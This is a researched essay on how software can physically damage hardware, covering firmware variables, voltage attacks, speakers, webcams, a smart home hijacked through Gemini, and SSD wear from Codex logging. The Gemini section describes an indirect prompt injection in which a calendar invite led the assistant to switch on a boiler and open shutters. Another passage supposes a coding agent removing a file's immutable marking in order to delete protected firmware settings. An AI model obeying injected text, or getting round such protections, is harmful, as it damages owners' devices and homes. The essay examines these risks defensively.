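After the MSI failure, a forum member asked the developers of systemd to make the variables read-only by default. systemd starts and manages other programs on most Linux systems, and it also attaches special file systems such as efivarfs when the computer starts. Lennart Poettering, its lead developer, refused and closed the request. Roth (2016) relayed his reply on a mailing list for the CentOS distribution. Poettering said that some tools need to write to the variables, and that Linux also gives administrators raw access to the drive,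 which they can use to ruin a system. He thought there was good reason to let only the administrator account, root, write to the variables, "but beyond that: root can do anything really".

Cleaver (2016), in *systemd should mount efivarfs as read-only by default*, made the same request to the Fedora distribution. Cleaver suggested that programs needing to change a variable could get permission first, or tell the administrator to make the variables writable. Fedora closed the request in less than two hours because the systemd project had already rejected it.

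Garrett defended systemd and took the blame himself. In a Twitter post that Techworm reproduced, he wrote that his kernel code had allowed people to destroy their firmware, and "I think you get to blame me instead". He also criticized the firmware, describing it with an obscenity. Eight years later, Garrett still took responsibility. Writing as mjg59 (2024) in *tmpfiles footgun, apply directly to the forehead*, he said that he had decided to let people delete the variables like files and had intended them to be writable by default.

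One of Poettering's critics, linuxrocks123 (2016), argued in *Ubuntu 16.04 LTS (Xenial Xerus) released* that if the kernel should avoid triggering dangerous firmware faults, systemd should avoid triggering dangerous kernel behaviour. systemd could have made the variables writable only when it needed to change one. Garrett answered that this would break people's scripts and make existing instructions wrong, whereas a kernel fix would break nothing. linuxrocks123 said that breaking scripts was less harmful than breaking computers.

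Making the variables read-only also had a less obvious drawback. A member of the Arch forum tried it and then installed a boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. The installer warned that it could not save the new startup entry, but its last line reported that it had finished without errors, so anyone who read only that line would have thought the installation had worked.

Poettering was right that an administrator has many other ways to ruin a system, but he equated two quite different losses when he made the comparison with the drive. In a 2017 debate among the developers of Gentoo, another distribution, Andrew Savchenko wrote in *newsitem* that people can restore a drive's data from a backup, while disabled hardware may be beyond repair or need difficult soldering. Another participant thought that accidental writes to the drive were much more likely to cause harm and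 were harder to fix. Such writes are probably more common, but an administrator can prepare for the loss of a drive's contents, whereas most people can't keep a spare motherboard. Gentoo's own startup system, OpenRC, made the variables read-only by default from version 0.28.

### Most variables become immutable

By April 2016 the kernel developers had released a repair that did not depend on systemd. In *efi*, the note that accompanied the change, Jones described the laptop failures as "100% bugs" in the firmware that the manufacturers needed to fix. Until they did, he wrote, it shouldn't be easy to disable a machine by accident. He couldn't forbid all deletion because some programs rely on it, and he considered it unworkable to identify every variable that was dangerous to delete. He therefore made all variables immutable by default, apart from a short list of exceptions.

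Nobody, including the administrator, can change or delete an immutable file until somebody removes the marking. The variables that are not marked immutable are mostly settings that the UEFI standard defines, such as the startup list and the language. For many of these, the kernel checks that a new value has the right form before saving it. Crash records are also left unmarked, because people need to delete them to free up space. Programs that have a good reason to change any other variable can remove the marking from that one first.

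According to the kernel documentation, an administrator can still delete the protected variables. The change only prevents accidents. Someone who tries to delete every file on the system now gets an error for each protected variable, and the variable remains. Deleting one deliberately requires a separate step that has no other purpose. In August 2016, an Arch Linux user asked why the system was refusing an operation on the variables even though they were supposed to be writable. Kyle, replying on the distribution's mailing list, suggested the new protection was the cause.

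The protection is still the default, according to the documentation, and the Linux kernel developers were still fixing bugs in efivarfs in early 2026. Startup systems differ on whether they make the variables writable, but the kernel marks them immutable either way. Some distributions have also moved crash records elsewhere. Oracle ships Linux kernels that by default store these records in a separate area designed for them, and use the UEFI variables only if an administrator selects them.

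### What this means for a coding agent

Coding agents have already deleted users' home directories by running clean-up commands that removed more than intended. If an agent with administrator privileges made the same mistake across a whole Linux system today, it would delete the operating system and might delete the startup list, but the firmware should still have the protected settings it needs to start. The owner could then reinstall from a memory stick. The protection works equally well against a single careless command whether a person or an agent issues it.

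A person who sees that the system has refused to delete a firmware setting will often stop, or at least ask somebody, as the Arch user did. But a coding agent's job includes getting past errors, and this one looks like an ordinary permissions problem, with no indication that the file is a firmware setting or that deleting it could disable the computer. An agent with administrator privileges could look up the cause, find that the file is marked immutable, remove the marking and try again as part of the same clean-up. The kernel would treat this as an administrator's deliberate decision, although neither the user nor the agent had decided to risk the hardware.

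Poettering notes in his reply that only the administrator can write to the variables, a barrier that troubleshooting does not remove so easily. An agent in an ordinary account cannot delete a protected variable or remove its marking unless the account can run commands as administrator. The Samsung repair also works well here, because Linux checks the free space each time a program tries to save a variable, whatever the reason.

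## Processor voltage and heat

The Samsung and MSI laptops failed because of data stored in or missing from their firmware settings, and their motherboard chips were probably undamaged. Software can also damage a chip itself, because it helps set the processor's voltage.

### Why processors let software adjust voltage

A processor works in steps, timed by a clock that ticks billions of times a second. In each step, signals must pass through chains of transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip, and settle before the next tick. Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so a faster clock needs more voltage, which produces more heat. The power a processor uses for switching rises roughly in proportion to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage. Raising the voltage by 10% at the same clock speed increases this power by about 21%.

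Modern processors adjust their voltage and temperature while they run, partly to save energy. A computer that is waiting for its owner to type needs very little speed, so running it at full voltage would waste energy. *V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) gives heat as another reason. A modern chip has billions of transistors and would overheat if it ran them all at once, so large parts of it have to stay off at any moment. Manufacturers let software take part in these adjustments because the operating system has information that the processor lacks, such as whether the owner has chosen a battery-saving mode. The operating system normally picks from pairs of speed and voltage that the manufacturer has matched, or gives the processor a range to choose from.

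Overclocking, or running a chip faster than its rated speed, let software change much more. Enthusiasts used to change the voltage in a firmware menu before the operating system started. Intel later offered a Windows program that changes it while the computer is running. AMD's guide to its desktop tuning program describes a manual mode in which users set speed and voltage within limits shown on the screen. Kenjar and colleagues noticed that Intel's official documentation did not cover the control that Intel's program uses, and assumed Intel had left it out because changing the voltage "can easily damage the hardware". Other people had already worked out how to use the control by studying the software.

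A program needs administrator privileges to use these controls. An agent in an ordinary account can make the processor busy, which indirectly changes its speed and voltage, but it can't choose a voltage outside the manufacturer's range.

### Too much voltage and too little

Transistors contain insulating layers only a few nanometres thick. If the voltage is high enough, current breaks through the insulation and leaves a permanent fault. This can happen immediately, or after months of gradual weakening if the voltage is only somewhat too high. Extra voltage also drives more current through the chip and the metal contacts that supply it, and the heat can melt or deform them. The owner then needs a new processor, and sometimes a new motherboard.

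With too little voltage, signals arrive late and the chip records wrong values. This usually crashes the computer, which then restarts and works normally. But Kenjar and colleagues found that a processor could also keep running and produce wrong results. Intel's processors have circuits that detect hardware errors and can correct some of them, but the circuits did not detect these errors. The voltage at which errors began varied between processor models, and the cores, or processing units, within a chip failed differently.

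Too little voltage mainly endangers data. Suppose an agent lowers a laptop's processor voltage to make the fans quieter, following advice posted about a different model. The laptop might pass a few tests but occasionally save a wrong number in a file. Restoring the original voltage would stop new errors but wouldn't correct the ones already saved.

Two attacks from 2019, Plundervolt and V0LTpwn, deliberately caused calculation errors in Intel processors by lowering their voltage. The attackers needed administrator access to the computer, but not physical access. They targeted SGX, an Intel feature that protects sensitive calculations even from the machine's own administrator. Researchers had done something similar to a smartphone in 2017, but Kenjar and colleagues, who developed V0LTpwn, wrote that people had thought it unlikely on PC processors. Intel was still working on a fix when they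 published. According to Chen and Oswald's *PMFault* (2023), the fix was an update to the processor's internal code that disabled the software control for lowering the voltage and let remote users of SGX check that it was off.

### The path through the management controller

Intel's repair covered requests that software made through the processor, but the voltage itself comes from a separate chip on the motherboard, the voltage regulator. Every PC has a connection that carries the processor's voltage requests to the regulator. Many servers have a second connection to the regulator, which manufacturers use for monitoring and fine adjustment.

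Chen and Oswald, both at the University of Birmingham, examined a widely used Supermicro server motherboard. On this board, the extra connection also led to the management controller, which staff use to control the server remotely. The management controller could send the regulator instructions that overrode the processor's. It also accepted requests from anyone with root access to the server's own operating system, without requiring the management controller's password.

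These requests bypassed the processor, so its protections did not apply. The regulator could have blocked a dangerous voltage, but it had no fixed upper limit, and software could change the limits it did have. Chen and Oswald noted that the management software could work exactly as intended and still allow the damage. Each part worked as designed, but nobody seems to have considered what an administrator could do with the parts connected in this way.

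Researchers used only software with root access to raise the voltage of a Xeon processor well above the range Intel specifies. Within a few seconds, the processor was permanently dead and the server could not start. They repeated the experiment on an identical Xeon with the same result, then stopped "for environmental and financial reasons". The results show that root access could destroy a processor on this board, but two processors are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

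Chen and Oswald also used the path to lower the voltage. In 253 automated tests over about nine hours, they caused errors in 194, and 66 of those errors let them work out an encryption key that SGX was supposed to protect. The computer sometimes crashed, so they connected a small device to its power button to restart it between tests. Intel's remote check could not detect the problem because it does not cover the management controller's firmware or the motherboard's wiring.

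The board had two jumpers that could disconnect the regulator from this path, but Supermicro connected them by default, and neither the user manual nor the quick reference guide mentioned them. The write-protect jumpers of the CIH era and the signature check on the Polish controllers had the same weakness.

On a board from another manufacturer, the researchers could not set the voltage precisely, but they could cut the processor's power. Restarting the server remotely put it into an endless loop, and it recovered only after someone disconnected the power in person. No part was damaged, but such a failure in a distant data centre could cause hours of downtime.

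### The vendors' responses and the limits of root

Chen and Oswald reported the attacks to Supermicro and Intel in spring 2022. Supermicro acknowledged the problem and said it was looking into fixes for the generation of boards they had tested. It also said that the attacks did not work on its next generation, and it lent Chen and Oswald a server to check this. They found that the management controller on the newer board accepted only properly signed firmware and filtered the messages it passed to the voltage regulator. Supermicro had designed these protections before it received the report. Intel examined only its own server motherboards, found that they were not vulnerable, and did not comment on what the findings meant for SGX.

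Chen and Oswald did not think signed firmware was enough, because somebody might later find another way to send messages to the regulator. For the long term, they recommended a regulator with a voltage limit built into the hardware, which would apply to every request regardless of the program that made it or that program's privileges. In the meantime, they wanted the manual to explain the jumpers. They also suggested a filter to block dangerous messages, but warned that blocking everything related to overclocking would affect people who wanted to overclock.

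They based this on the principle that root should have full control of the software on the processor but "*should not* be able to cause any physical damage to the system". Lennart Poettering, who had refused to make firmware settings read-only in systemd, took nearly the opposite view when he said that root could do anything. A good argument for the principle is that the person with root access may not own the hardware. Some data centres, for example, rent whole servers to customers and give them root access. An owner who gives an agent root access is in a similar position, since the agent can destroy a processor that the owner has to replace.

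Taken literally, the principle is too strict, because saving files wears out a solid-state drive and no computer can block that. The principle works much better for sudden destruction, because nobody needs a server that can supply a voltage that would destroy its processor. Overclockers want to exceed the rated range, but a hardware limit could allow some of this while blocking voltages that destroy a chip immediately.

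Chen and Oswald also raised the possibility that criminals could threaten to destroy a processor unless its owner paid a ransom. Criminals could make money from a believable threat, but not from the destruction itself.

### The Ryzen failures of 2023

Ordinary owners ran into a similar problem in April 2023, when some of AMD's new Ryzen 7000X3D desktop processors burned out. *MSI Addresses CPU Voltages on AM5 Motherboards for Ryzen 7000X3D Processors* (Bonshor, 2023) reproduces a photograph of scorch marks in the motherboard's socket and a large bulge on the underside of the chip. The X3D models have extra memory stacked on top of the processor, which makes it harder for heat to escape.

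About a month earlier, Roman Hartung, a professional overclocker known as der8auer, had destroyed a similar chip at a laboratory owned by the motherboard maker ASUS. PC Gamer's *Pro overclocker bricks AMD's best gaming chip without really trying* reported that the chip failed when Hartung raised the voltage, before he put it under load. Hartung thought it might have been bad luck, but the firmware menu offered voltages far higher than the one that destroyed the chip, even though AMD and ASUS had not intended the chip to run at those voltages.

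Owners could also raise the voltage without setting it themselves. Memory modules often come with a profile called EXPO, which runs the memory at its advertised speed. Selecting it can also increase the voltage to the part of the processor that communicates with the memory. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen 7000 Burning Out* (2023) reported, citing several anonymous sources, that either an EXPO profile or a manual change could raise this voltage to an unsafe level. EXPO officially counts as overclocking, so the warranty does not cover the damage, although Tom's Hardware did not expect the companies to enforce this exclusion. Owners had reason to feel misled, because manufacturers advertised the profile.

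The sources also said that some chips had not shut themselves down because the excess voltage had destroyed their temperature sensors and thermal protection. AMD's recent processors often run at about 95°C in normal use, and draw more power until they reach their temperature limit. A chip with dead sensors could not detect the limit, so it kept drawing power until it overheated. According to btarunr's *AMD Ryzen 7000X3D Processors Prone to Physical Damage with Voltage-assisted Overclocking*, the hardware testing site Igor's Lab offered a different explanation. It identified six power contacts beneath the stacked memory as the most likely to burn, and suggested that AMD's protections could not stop them from overheating.

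The two explanations are compatible, but the reports differed on which voltage was responsible. btarunr blamed the main supply to the processor's cores, while Tom's Hardware's sources blamed the supply that EXPO raises. AMD initially said only that it was investigating a "limited number" of reports. According to AnandTech, AMD announced on 27 April that it had found the cause and had sent motherboard makers new firmware that, among other measures, capped the supply raised by EXPO. This strongly supports the account from Tom's Hardware's sources. AMD's statement did not mention the sensors, so that part of the explanation still depends on anonymous sources.

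Motherboard makers had started to restrict voltage before AMD announced the cause. ASUS limited the supply voltage that EXPO uses. MSI released firmware that let owners of X3D chips lower the core voltage but not raise it. It put the same restriction in MSI Center, its Windows program for adjusting the computer, and offered an automatic performance mode instead of manual changes. This first update focused on the core voltage, so it may not have addressed the main cause. Four days later, MSI said that its next firmware would prioritize limiting the EXPO supply voltage and would extend this limit to ordinary Ryzen 7000 chips.

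Letting owners lower the voltage but not raise it was a sensible compromise, because too low a voltage may cause crashes or wrong results but will not burn the chip. For a computer-use agent, the restriction in MSI Center probably matters more than the one in the firmware menu, because the agent can click through a Windows program but normally cannot operate a menu that appears before Windows starts.

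Sources told Tom's Hardware that motherboard makers could still let owners exceed AMD's cap, because regulators on the motherboard set the processor's voltage. PMFault worked for the same reason. A limit inside the processor or its firmware works only if the regulator follows it, so Chen and Oswald wanted the limit in the regulator.

Early reports mentioned only ASUS boards, but Tom's Hardware confirmed failures on boards from other makers. AMD did not say how many chips had failed. The reports have not stopped entirely. TechSpot's *Another Ryzen 7 7800X3D reportedly burns out despite AMD's voltage fix* (2026) describes a three-month-old chip that was damaged beyond repair in an MSI motherboard with up-to-date firmware. This single account from a Reddit user does not establish that voltage was the cause. In November 2026, more than three years after the first failures, AMD released firmware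 that set a maximum core voltage for some Ryzen 8000 processors, and ASUS and MSI began to distribute it (TechPowerUp, *AMD AGESA 1.3.0.1f Patch Arrives to Limit Max vCore*).

### Graphics cards that failed during a game

Thermal protection usually keeps a heavy workload from doing lasting damage. In July 2021, though, some people who tried an early version of Amazon's online game New World found that their graphics cards had stopped working. Many of the reports involved the RTX 3090, then one of the most powerful gaming cards. The game's menu did not limit how many images the card drew per second, so a fast card could draw a very large number while the player was doing nothing.

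In a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Amazon Games insists New World is safe to play*, Amazon said that New World made only standard requests to Windows and was safe to play. It also promised to limit the menu's frame rate that day. The game drew images through Windows as other games do, without changing the graphics card's voltage or firmware or needing special access to the hardware.

EVGA, which made many of the failed cards, sent its customers replacements and X-rayed 24 of the dead cards. Liu reported in *Poor Soldering, Not Amazon, Killed 24 EVGA RTX 3090 GPUs* that the company found poor soldering around the components that control the card's power supply. The cards came from an early production run in 2020. EVGA did not say how many RTX 3090 cards it had sold, but told PCWorld that the faulty batch was significantly less than 1% of them, according to Wccftech's *Poor PCB Soldering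 Design Impacted EVGA’s GeForce RTX 3090 Graphics Cards*.

Many people had suspected the fan controller, partly because monitoring programs seemed to show it malfunctioning. EVGA firmly denied that the controller was to blame. Dexter wrote in *EVGA explains why some of its RTX 3090s were blowing up* that popular monitoring programs had misreported the controller's data, while EVGA's own program showed it correctly. EVGA released an update so that the other programs could read the controller properly. An agent that monitors a machine's temperature and fans while it works would depend on similar readings, so it could stop a job over a nonexistent fault or continue despite a real one.

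EVGA's explanation is fairly credible because the company was admitting to a fault in its own product. But it had an interest in keeping the problem small, and its X-rays cover only its own 24 cards. Liu also mentions alleged failures of other cards, including some with AMD chips, which EVGA's soldering cannot explain. A weak solder joint can survive light use and fail under a heavy load, so the game's menu may well have triggered failures in EVGA's cards that would otherwise have come later, perhaps in another game. Liu reported no new failures after Amazon limited the frame rate.

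Thermal shutdown is a poor defence against this kind of fault. A card measures its temperature only at certain points, so a badly made joint elsewhere can fail while the measured temperature is still acceptable. Neither the owner nor a program using the card can detect the weak joint beforehand. If a coding agent were the first program to load the card fully, the owner would probably blame the agent. In one sense the owner would be right, because the card would have lasted longer without the agent, but the manufacturer would still be responsible for the defect.

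### A phone battery damaged by malware

Kaspersky (2017) described Loapi, a malicious Android program that spread through advertisements and pretended to be antivirus software or an adult app. It could show advertisements, sign the owner up for paid services and use the phone to attack websites. It also mined the digital currency Monero for the criminals behind it, which kept the processor busy with calculations. Kaspersky reported that the heat from this work deformed the battery of its test phone 48 hours after infection.

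Loapi repeatedly prompted phone owners for administrator rights until they agreed, then used those rights to resist removal. It did not need these rights to heat the phone, because ordinary apps can also keep a processor busy. Kaspersky believed that the swollen battery was an unintended side effect of the criminals' failure to optimise the program, since a working phone would have earned them more.

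The evidence comes from one phone, which Kaspersky says it chose at random. The test shows that the damage can happen but not how common it was among infected phones. One of the company's experts went further and said the malware could "simply destroy the phone". Kaspersky sells security software and had a reason to make the threat sound dramatic, but it also published a photograph of the phone.

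The phone's thermal protection evidently did not save the battery. A likely reason is that lithium batteries tolerate much less heat than processors do. A processor can stay within its own limit while slowly heating the battery beside it until gas builds up inside and makes it swell. Slowing the processor reduces the heat, but if the battery is still too warm, the damage continues for as long as the program runs.

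A coding agent with an ordinary account can also heat a computer all night by building and testing software. It will usually produce less heat than a currency miner, because the AI model normally runs in a distant data centre and the owner's computer spends much of the time waiting for instructions. But a job that the agent leaves running, such as a test that never finishes, may keep the computer at full load until somebody notices, unless the harness sets a time limit.

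## Speakers, cameras and connected devices

An ordinary program can also burn out a laptop's speakers by playing sound. Each speaker contains a small coil of wire, called the voice coil, next to a magnet. Current through the coil makes it move back and forth, which produces the sound. Most of the electrical power turns into heat, and a laptop speaker has very little metal to absorb it.

The volume setting is a poor guide to how hot the coil will get. Tweeters, the speakers that play high notes, usually receive little power because most music has little energy in that range. Some artificial sounds send them much more power at the same volume and can overheat them quickly. A volume limit low enough to protect the tweeters from the worst possible sound would make normal music too quiet.

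### A test on a MacBook Air

Asahi Linux brings Linux to Macs with Apple's own processors. In 2022 the project had working speaker drivers for months but left them switched off because the developers suspected that people could destroy their speakers with them. One developer tested this on a MacBook Air M2 and quickly blew the tweeters, "even with some sensible volume limits", according to Asahi Linux's *Updates galore! November 2022 Progress Report* (2022). This was one laptop running unfinished software. macOS has a protection that Linux lacked at the time, so the incident doesn't show that playing music endangers a Mac running macOS.

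Asahi Linux's *speakersafetyd* (2022) explains why Linux lacked speaker protection. Small speakers are cheap and fragile, and they sound good only when the amplifier drives them hard. Many amplifier chips limit the power themselves. The chips in most of these Macs only measure the voltage and current going to each speaker, and Apple's audio software in macOS limits the power. Replacing macOS therefore removes the protection without changing any hardware.

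The Asahi developers wrote their own version, which multiplies the voltage by the current to get the power entering the coil and uses this to estimate the coil's temperature. It also has to estimate the temperature of the magnet, which warms more slowly and makes it harder for the coil to cool. If the coil gets too hot, the program turns the speaker down until the coil cools. Music can therefore play loudly most of the time, and only unusually demanding sounds get quieter.

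The estimate depends on the physical properties of each speaker. Apple had not used such a model on its 13-inch M1 laptops, so the developers planned to work out the values themselves. Copper's resistance rises as it gets hotter, so they could play a test signal and calculate the coil's resistance to find out how much a given amount of power heated it.

### A driver that defaults to low volume

The finished program, also called speakersafetyd, runs in the background under its own account, separately from the software that plays sound. Browsers and music players can send any sound, because speakersafetyd adjusts the amplifier's volume after the sound has left them.

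The kernel driver is designed to protect the speakers even when the program isn't running. According to Linux Mint's *speakersafetyd*, the kernel keeps the speakers at a low volume until the program starts. If the program hits an unrecoverable error or an operation takes too long, it shuts down and the kernel returns the speakers to a safe state. Asahi Linux's *New in Fedora Asahi Remix* (2024) describes a stricter response, in which the kernel cuts all power to the speakers if any part of the protection fails. The project's documentation mentions both disabling the speakers and limiting their volume, so the response may depend on the fault.

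If the speaker protection program on an Asahi laptop is missing or broken, the speakers become quiet or silent. The developers didn't have to predict why the program might stop, because the speakers are safe whether it crashes, an upgrade leaves it out, or a coding agent closes it while tidying up background processes. By contrast, the write-protect jumpers of the CIH era did nothing unless somebody switched them on, and some Ryzen chips reportedly kept drawing power after their temperature sensors had burned out.

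This arrangement can't detect a mistake in the temperature model. A program with the wrong values for a speaker would run normally and let the coil overheat. The developers therefore added a second limit, which trips if the program has to turn the volume down further than normal music should require. The speakers then go silent for about a second and come back at a lower volume, and the program saves a record that the owner can send to the developers. Asahi Linux planned to remove this limit once it was confident in the software. The project had not fully validated the model on every Mac, and enabled the speakers only on those where it considered them safe.

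A silent speaker also looks like a fault. In *MacBook Air M2 (J413) Built-in Audio Speakers*, a Fedora forum discussion, a user found that the laptop listed its speakers as the default output but played nothing through them, while headphones worked. Upgrading the operating system didn't help. The user eventually discovered that speakersafetyd was missing and fixed the problem by installing a package. This was the right repair, but nothing in the symptoms showed that the silence was deliberate. Asahi's documentation warns that people who force the speakers on for an unsupported model "may very well blow up" them. An agent told to get the sound working could do the same without knowing that the silence protects the speakers.

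A simpler version of the same idea is a fixed volume limit in the driver, which Hovold (2024) proposed in *ASoC* for Linux on the Lenovo ThinkPad X13s. A configuration file already set a low volume whenever the speakers came on, but users could still turn it up. Hovold moved the limit into the driver to reduce the risk of damage until Linux had active protection for those speakers or somebody had established that higher levels were safe. The fixed limit needs no temperature model or background program, but it keeps the speakers quiet even when louder music would be harmless, which Asahi's developers wanted to avoid.

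### Webcams that accepted unsigned firmware

In August 2025, researchers at the security company Eclypsium presented a flaw in two Lenovo webcams, the 510 FHD and the Performance FHD, each of which is a small computer running Linux. SecurityWeek's *BadCam* reported that neither webcam checked new firmware for a valid signature, so software on the host computer could replace the webcam's firmware over the cable already connecting them.

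The researchers were interested in spying and control and did not intend to break the camera. An altered camera could issue commands to the computer, and could infect it again after the owner had wiped the drive and reinstalled the operating system. A device that accepts any firmware also has little protection against a damaged file or one meant for a different model. An agent that tried to update such a camera could therefore leave it unable to start.

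Lenovo fixed the flaw in firmware version 4.8.0. The owner has to download and run an update tool, and many people probably never think of updating a webcam.

Lenovo and Eclypsium described the risk differently. The public record of the flaw, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (2025), refers to an attacker "with physical access" who writes firmware over USB. Eclypsium said an attacker who had taken control of the computer could do this remotely. Eclypsium's description is more useful for judging what an agent could do, because an agent running on the computer can already use the USB connection without anyone touching the camera.

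### Gemini and the smart home

Software can also operate hardware that isn't attached to the computer. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes a demonstration that three researchers ran on their own accounts in a Tel Aviv flat. They put instructions for Gemini, Google's AI assistant, into a calendar invitation. After a user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it followed the instructions and turned off the lights, rolled up the shutters on four windows and switched on the boiler. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text from an outsider as instructions from its user.

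The lights, shutters and boiler did only what their manufacturers designed them to do, so there was no physical side effect in the sense of wear or damage, and the owner could have reversed each change. The demonstration is relevant here because of the permission Gemini held. According to Google, connecting Google Home, its smart-home service, to Gemini lets the assistant control the same homes and devices as the signed-in account, including any added later. A person who agrees to this to control a few lamps may buy a connected heater a year later, and Gemini can then operate the heater too.

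When Google launched smart home control in the Gemini app in November 2024, it blocked some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors (Willison, 2024, *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*). Gemini could still control lights, heating and window coverings. Google also warned users not to rely on Gemini where someone could get hurt if a device failed to start or stop. That warning covers instructions Gemini fails to carry out, but not actions that no user requested, such as starting the boiler in Tel Aviv when none of the residents had asked for it.

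In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair rated the risk of 14 scenarios by how easy the attack was and how bad the result could be. Three of the scenarios were attacks on the windows, the boiler and the lights, and most of the other 11 involved data or privacy. The researchers rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse. They gave opening the windows the highest rating, "critical", because an outsider could photograph the residents. They also considered it a severe safety risk because a burglar could climb in. If only the shutters moved, as Wired's description suggests, a burglary is less likely, but an outsider could still photograph the residents. The researchers rated the boiler and the lights "high" because the attack was easy and they judged its effect on safety to be moderate.

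Nassi and colleagues rated most of the attacks "very likely" because an attacker needed only a laptop, some computing skill and the victim's email address, but they did not measure how often such attacks happen. Andy Wen, who manages security products at Google, told Wired that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare" and that nobody had exploited these flaws maliciously. He also said the researchers had changed the default setting for who could add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked through email subjects and document titles.

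The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then required user confirmation for more of Gemini's sensitive actions, tightened its handling of web links and improved its detection of injected instructions. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to turn on a boiler. Wen also told Wired that there were "certain things that should not be fully automated".

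Confirmation is probably the most important of these changes for physical devices because it still works when the detection fails, though it depends on people reading what they approve. Nassi and colleagues also suggested a countdown with a cancel button and a way to undo an action, such as a button that closes the windows again. Undoing works well for a shutter, or for a boiler if someone notices soon enough, but it can't repair a burnt-out tweeter.

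The paper estimates that its proposed defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower. This is a judgement about how much harder the attacks would become, and the researchers did not test it against a system with those defences in place. Writing for Google, Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, said that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem a company solves and moves on from. Google now keeps its rules on confirmation, and on which tools Gemini may use one after another, in a central system that staff can update quickly. Two months later, Caswell (2026), in *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp*, reported that a security company had found another prompt injection flaw in Gemini.

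### What the operating system can check

When a program plays a sound, the operating system can check whether the account has permission to use the speakers, which it nearly always does. But the danger to the speaker coil depends on the particular sound and how long it lasts, which the operating system doesn't check. The driver's limit works better because it applies to every program and account.

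An operating system can check whether an account may send data to a webcam, but it doesn't normally examine whether that data is a new picture setting or a complete replacement for the firmware. The camera itself has to check the firmware's signature. An administrator could reduce the risk by blocking a program's access to the webcam, but the program would then be unable to use it.

The owner had given Gemini access to the boiler through a Google account, and the operating system had no control over the boiler. A phone's permissions apply to the phone's hardware and data, not to appliances that the account can reach over the internet. Administrator privileges were one of the preconditions for the Surface backlight incident, but taking them away from Gemini would not have helped here.

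A coding agent running in an ordinary account may find a saved login for a smart-home service among the owner's files, and a computer-use agent may work in a browser where the owner is already signed in to the service. Either agent could then operate the owner's heating, even if the computer's operating system has given it no permission to control hardware. To prevent this, the owner has to keep the login away from the agent or restrict what the online account allows.

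## Codex logging and the wear of solid-state drives

A program running under an ordinary account can also wear out the drive it writes to. A solid-state drive stores data in flash memory, where each cell holds an electric charge behind a thin layer of insulation. Each write and erase pushes electrons through the insulation and damages it slightly. After hundreds or thousands of cycles, depending on the type of flash, a cell leaks charge too quickly for the drive to read it reliably.

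A solid-state drive, like the firmware of the Samsung laptops, can erase flash memory only in whole blocks, so it saves a small change as a new copy elsewhere and clears the old one later. Before it erases a block, it has to copy any data that is still current to another block. The cells therefore absorb more data than the program sent, an effect called write amplification. The drive also spreads writes over all its cells, so a program that keeps rewriting one small file wears the whole drive fairly evenly.

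Manufacturers commonly rate a 1 TB consumer drive for about 600 TB of writes, enough to fill it 600 times. This rating is mainly a warranty limit: the manufacturer will replace a drive that fails within a set number of years, unless the rated amount has already been written to it. Under the industry's usual test standard, a consumer drive that has just reached its rating should still keep its data for a year without power. According to *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* (2026), many drives continue to work after several times their rated amount of writes.

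### From the logging change to the issue of 14 June

Codex keeps its diagnostic logs in a small database on the user's own computer. OpenAI uses them to investigate errors, but only if the user chooses to send them in a report. *37 ТБ мусора за три недели. OpenAI Codex незаметно убивает накопители пользователей* (Antipov, 2026) traces the problem to a change in February 2026, after which the logs recorded events at the most detailed level, called trace. Developers normally turn this level on briefly while looking for a fault.

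Notebookcheck found that about 71% of the entries were trace-level and of little diagnostic use to most people. They included raw network messages and routine events such as opening a system file. Codex also ignored the standard setting for reducing logging in this kind of software.

The program deleted old entries as fast as it added new ones. In one 15-second period it added 36,211 entries without changing the size of the database file. The database still wrote each entry to the drive, often more than once, because it first records a change in a temporary file and later copies it into the main one. Deleting an entry caused further writes.

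A user reported the problem to OpenAI on 10 April, with measurements of sustained writing at 5 to 16 mebibytes (about 5 to 17 megabytes) per second. At those rates, a computer running all day would write roughly 165 to 530 TB in a year, so the report already contained enough information to show that drives were at risk. *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* suggests that people judged the report by the usual measures, file size and free space, and saw nothing urgent.

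That explanation is plausible, but the file didn't stay small for everybody. *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes a disk that kept filling up with trace entries. The user who posted it had written a script to clear the database's temporary file and close Codex, and asked why OpenAI had ignored the bug for so long. Another user shrank the database from 27 GB to 73 MB. So some people had noticed the logging, but they saw it as a shortage of disk space. They could free up space by deleting files, but that doesn't restore worn cells.

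On 14 June Rui Fan (1996fanrui), a developer on the management committee of the data-processing project Apache Flink, opened a new issue, *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year*, whose title also warned of the threat to the drive. About 37 TB had been written to Fan's 1 TB drive in 21 days. Checks of individual programs and files showed that the Codex logs were the main continuous source. Vaughan (2026) points out in *The 640 TB Silent Killer* that no runaway build or test was responsible. A developer who found heavy disk activity on a machine with a coding agent would probably suspect those first.

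### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI released a new version of Codex on 18 June, and its notes mentioned a database repair. Tutorial of Life (2026) pointed out that the repair was for a different bug and that the heavy writing continued. On 22 June, Fan's issue reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and The Register covered it. OpenAI merged its first repair for the heavy writing the same day.

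The company confirmed that its engineers knew about the problem. It said that Codex had been saving too much information, in a way that put far more load on the drive than expected.

Version 0.142.0, also released on 22 June, contained two fixes, according to IT之家's *Mac用户称OpenAI Codex导致电脑卡顿，关闭应用后也无法恢复* (2026). It reduced log writing by about 85% in a test by the person who had reported the problem. OpenAI planned a third fix for the next version. The company closed the issue on 23 June, nine days after Fan opened it and more than ten weeks after the April report. The technical evidence had changed little in between, but Fan had expressed it as a share of a drive's life, which is probably why OpenAI acted.

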